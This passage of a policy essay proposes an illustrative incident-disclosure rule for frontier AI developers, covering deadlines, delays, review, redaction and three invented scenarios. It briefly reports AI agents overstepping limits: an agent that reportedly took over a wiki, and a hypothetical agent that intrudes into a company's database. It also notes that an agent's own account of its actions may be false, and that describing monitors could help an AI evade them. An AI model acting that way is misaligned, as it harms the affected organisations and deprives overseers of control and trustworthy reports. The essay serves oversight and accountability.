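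Other developers need a separate channel. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to a designated government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Rival developers usually need a lesson they can apply and seldom need the evidence an investigator would want.

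> **4. Deadlines.** The company sends a first notice to the authority and any affected organisation within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger or an intruder may still be active, and within 72 hours otherwise. It then updates the authority every four weeks, informs other developers and the public within 30 days of the first notice, and sends the authority a full report within 60 days of that notice. If the event is a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the authority decides when the company informs other developers, and the company informs the public no later than the model's release. The company also reports to the authority on its internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly.

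The 24-hour and 72-hour limits come from the state laws, though those laws apply the 24-hour limit only when there is danger to life. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would also set a 72-hour limit for security incidents at large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

METR's template lists seven items for a first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence linking the model to the incident, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. The root-cause analysis can come later. A company will rarely know all seven items within a day, so it should send what it has and mark the gaps. The template waives its deadlines in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them. The illustration has no such waiver, because a first notice can be a single paragraph.

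METR's template and the EU Code both make the final report due 60 days after the incident is resolved. Since the company largely decides when an incident is resolved, the deadline in the illustration runs from the first notice instead. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI has set no timetable for complex cases, which include those where it may have to notify outsiders, the cases most likely to have a victim.

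*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes the 90-day report. The proposal covers models that a company uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models, whether or not the public can also use them. It combines reports on a fixed schedule, which are easier to enforce, with reports after each significant change, which are more informative but depend on the company noticing the change. Regular reports can also reveal a model that became dangerous through many small improvements, none of which triggered a report on its own.

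Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four pieces of information:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The next three clauses limit delay.

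> **5. Grounds for delay.** The company may delay all or part of what it tells other developers and the public if disclosure would help someone exploit an unrepaired flaw or escape a criminal investigation. It may never delay a first notice. Embarrassment, lost business and an unfinished investigation are not grounds for delay. **6. Who decides.** The chief risk officer may request a delay, and the chair of the board's risk committee must agree in writing. If they disagree, the company discloses on time. **7. Expiry.** A delay lasts 14 days. The same two people may renew it once. After that, only a court or the authority may extend it.

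The ban on hiding embarrassment comes from the US order on classified information, and the 14-day period comes from Project Zero's extension for software makers. METR's template lets a developer hold back an outside evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days, or longer if this is "exceptionally necessary". A developer that judges the necessity itself could use that exception to hold findings back for much longer. Clause 7 therefore lets an outsider decide on later extensions, much as the SEC's rule lets the US attorney general decide on delays.

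Both officials in clause 6 also come from METR's template. Its chief risk officer may not run research or product development, and its board-level committee can take concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. Suppose each would wrongly approve one in five unjustified delays. If their errors were independent, both would approve only one in 25. In practice their errors would overlap, because both hear the same briefing and want the company to do well. The second signature is still useful, but it can't replace the review in clause 9.

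> **8. Record.** The company records when its staff learned of the event, what they sent to whom, and the reasons for each delay or omission. It keeps this record and the technical evidence for at least five years.
>
> **9. Review.** Within 90 days of the first notice, an independent reviewer examines every delay and omission so far and publishes a judgement on whether each was justified. The reviewer also searches a sample of the company's records for events it failed to report.

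METR's template requires companies to keep incident records for five years and to show an outside expert everything they redact from public documents. The federal practices list evidence to preserve, including the model's weights, network logs and any actions the controls blocked. They also recommend keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs and having people verify the key facts. This matters because an agent's own account of what it did may be false.

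Lawyers may resist clause 8. A law firm writing in National Law Review notes that the federal practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The firm advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company could follow that advice and still keep a plain chronology outside the privileged file. Without one, the reviewer might not even be able to see when the company learned of an incident.

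### Protecting sensitive details

The company can send documents through encrypted file transfer or a secure collaboration platform. Auditors already use these tools routinely, according to Charnock and colleagues. Encryption protects a file on its way to the authority but does little once an intruder is inside the authority's computers. The first notice should therefore contain only what officials need to decide what to do next.

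More dangerous material can stay with the developer. METR's template includes on-site access as one way for outside evaluators to test a model. Officials could likewise read prompts and repeat tests on the company's machines, without taking copies. This is slower and gives the company some control over what officials see, so the authority should be able to choose which tests to run.

Some reviewers will need security clearance, for instance to examine results about nuclear weapons. For other work, METR's template requires reviewers to have technical skill and suitable security, and to agree to protect commercial secrets. Reviewers also need enough access to check the company's claims. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks in a report if nobody outside can examine its internal models. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some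 of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

The public summary should describe each omission specifically enough for readers to judge it. "We have removed some sensitive information" is too vague. A better note would be "We have removed two pages on how the agent got past the login screen, because the software's maker has not yet released a fix." METR's template matches California's law on the permitted grounds for redaction and the duty to describe and justify each redaction.

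Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to decide what to remove. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well rarely exposes a specific weakness, but describing the monitors that catch bad behaviour might help someone evade them. A company can also publish a rounded or relative figure when the exact one would reveal its research strategy, or give regulators the information first and publish it after a short delay.

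### Three invented situations

Suppose an unreleased model crosses the company's threshold in a test of whether it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. One tester suspects that the model merely memorised the answers. The company is unsure, but it has reason to believe that the model has the capability. Nobody is in imminent danger, so the company has 72 hours to notify the authority.

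Cleared reviewers then repeat the test at the company's office. If they confirm the result, officials can ask DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully. If they don't, the company sends a correction, and a few people have lost some days of work to a false alarm. The rule does not require the company to stop training the model.

In another case, an agent has entered a logistics company's database through a flaw in widely used software, and the flaw is still open. The developer has shut the agent down but can't tell whether it left itself a way back in, so the 24-hour limit applies. The developer phones the logistics company's security staff instead of writing to a general inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia. The staff need enough detail to block the flaw, even though making that detail public would be dangerous, just as a clinician may need a secret formula. The software's maker needs the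 full technical account immediately.

If the maker has not released a fix by day 30, the developer can still announce the intrusion. Only the method has to wait, and withholding it requires both signatures. The logistics company could ask not to be named, but it could not veto the announcement. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI already allows such requests.

Finally, suppose a log shows a large encrypted transfer from a server that holds model weights. Staff can't tell what was in it, and an intruder may still be active. The developer tells the police and the authority within 24 hours. The police suspect an employee and ask the developer in writing to stay silent for six weeks.

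The developer cannot withhold the first notice from the authority, but it can limit the notice to a few named officials, who need to know what a thief could do with the model. Public disclosure is not due until day 30, so one 14-day delay covers the six weeks. If the police want more time, the two officials can renew the delay until day 58, after which a court or the authority must decide. If the developer is publicly traded, it may have to tell investors sooner, because a police request does not suspend the SEC's rule.

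| Recipient | Possible help with a biological weapon | Agent in another company's system | Possible theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: first notice | 72 hours: the capability, the test, the company's confidence in the result and who can use the model | 24 hours: what the agent did, which system it entered and whether it may still have access | 24 hours: which model, what it can do and the evidence of theft |
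| Affected organisation | None yet | 24 hours: times, accounts, records the agent touched and how to block the flaw | None known |
| Others who must act | DNA suppliers, through the authority: what to screen for | Software maker, 24 hours: full details of the flaw | Police, 24 hours: logs and staff access records |
| Other developers | When the authority decides: which capability to test for | Day 30: the kind of fault; the method after a repair or when the delay expires | Day 44: how the thief may have got in |
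| Public | By release: the capability and safeguards, without test questions or answers | Day 30: the intrusion, without the method | Day 44: the suspected theft, without details that would help another thief |
| Authority: full report | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |

### Where the rule fails

The trigger contains the word "significant", whose meaning a company that prefers silence can dispute. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the illustrative rule, it could have argued that each edit to a dormant website was trivial.

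A list of examples and a requirement to count repeated actions as a single event would help. OpenAI has promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach. But some new behaviour will always fall outside any list, and sending every doubtful case to the authority would only shift the problem to the authority. Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incident information among the choices California must make as it implements SB 53.

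The authority may also be unable to keep a secret. In October 2026 the federal government was still designing its process for receiving incident reports, according to Hoefer, and a small state office may have no cleared staff. The company could deliver a bare notice in person and keep everything else on its premises, but officials can't do much to prepare with only that. A company could also use the authority's weak security as an excuse to tell it nothing. The two should therefore agree on a channel and test it with a harmless message before either has a reason to find fault with it.

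A company may be unable to obey two governments at once. If they only set different deadlines, the company can meet the shorter one. But suppose an American agency legally forbids it to tell any foreign body about a theft of model weights, while the EU Code gives it five days to inform the AI Office. The company's own rule cannot override either government, but it can require the company to ask the American agency for permission to send a minimal notice, urge the two governments to speak directly, and record the conflict for a reviewer with security clearance. If the agency refuses, the company has to choose which government to disobey. Only an agreement between the governments, made before the theft, would solve this.

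A chief executive could also order the officer on duty not to send the notice. METR's template lets the board's committee bypass the chief executive, forbids retaliation against people who share information with the authorities, and bans agreements that would stop employees from raising such concerns with officials. But these are the company's own promises, and a chief executive willing to break one may break the others. Publishing the rule in the company's safety framework would help somewhat, because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework.

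The chief executive could instead ask the board to weaken the rule. METR's template requires the people responsible for risk oversight and assurance to approve changes, but it lets the company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. The illustrative rule would also need a waiting period of perhaps six months before any loosening took effect.
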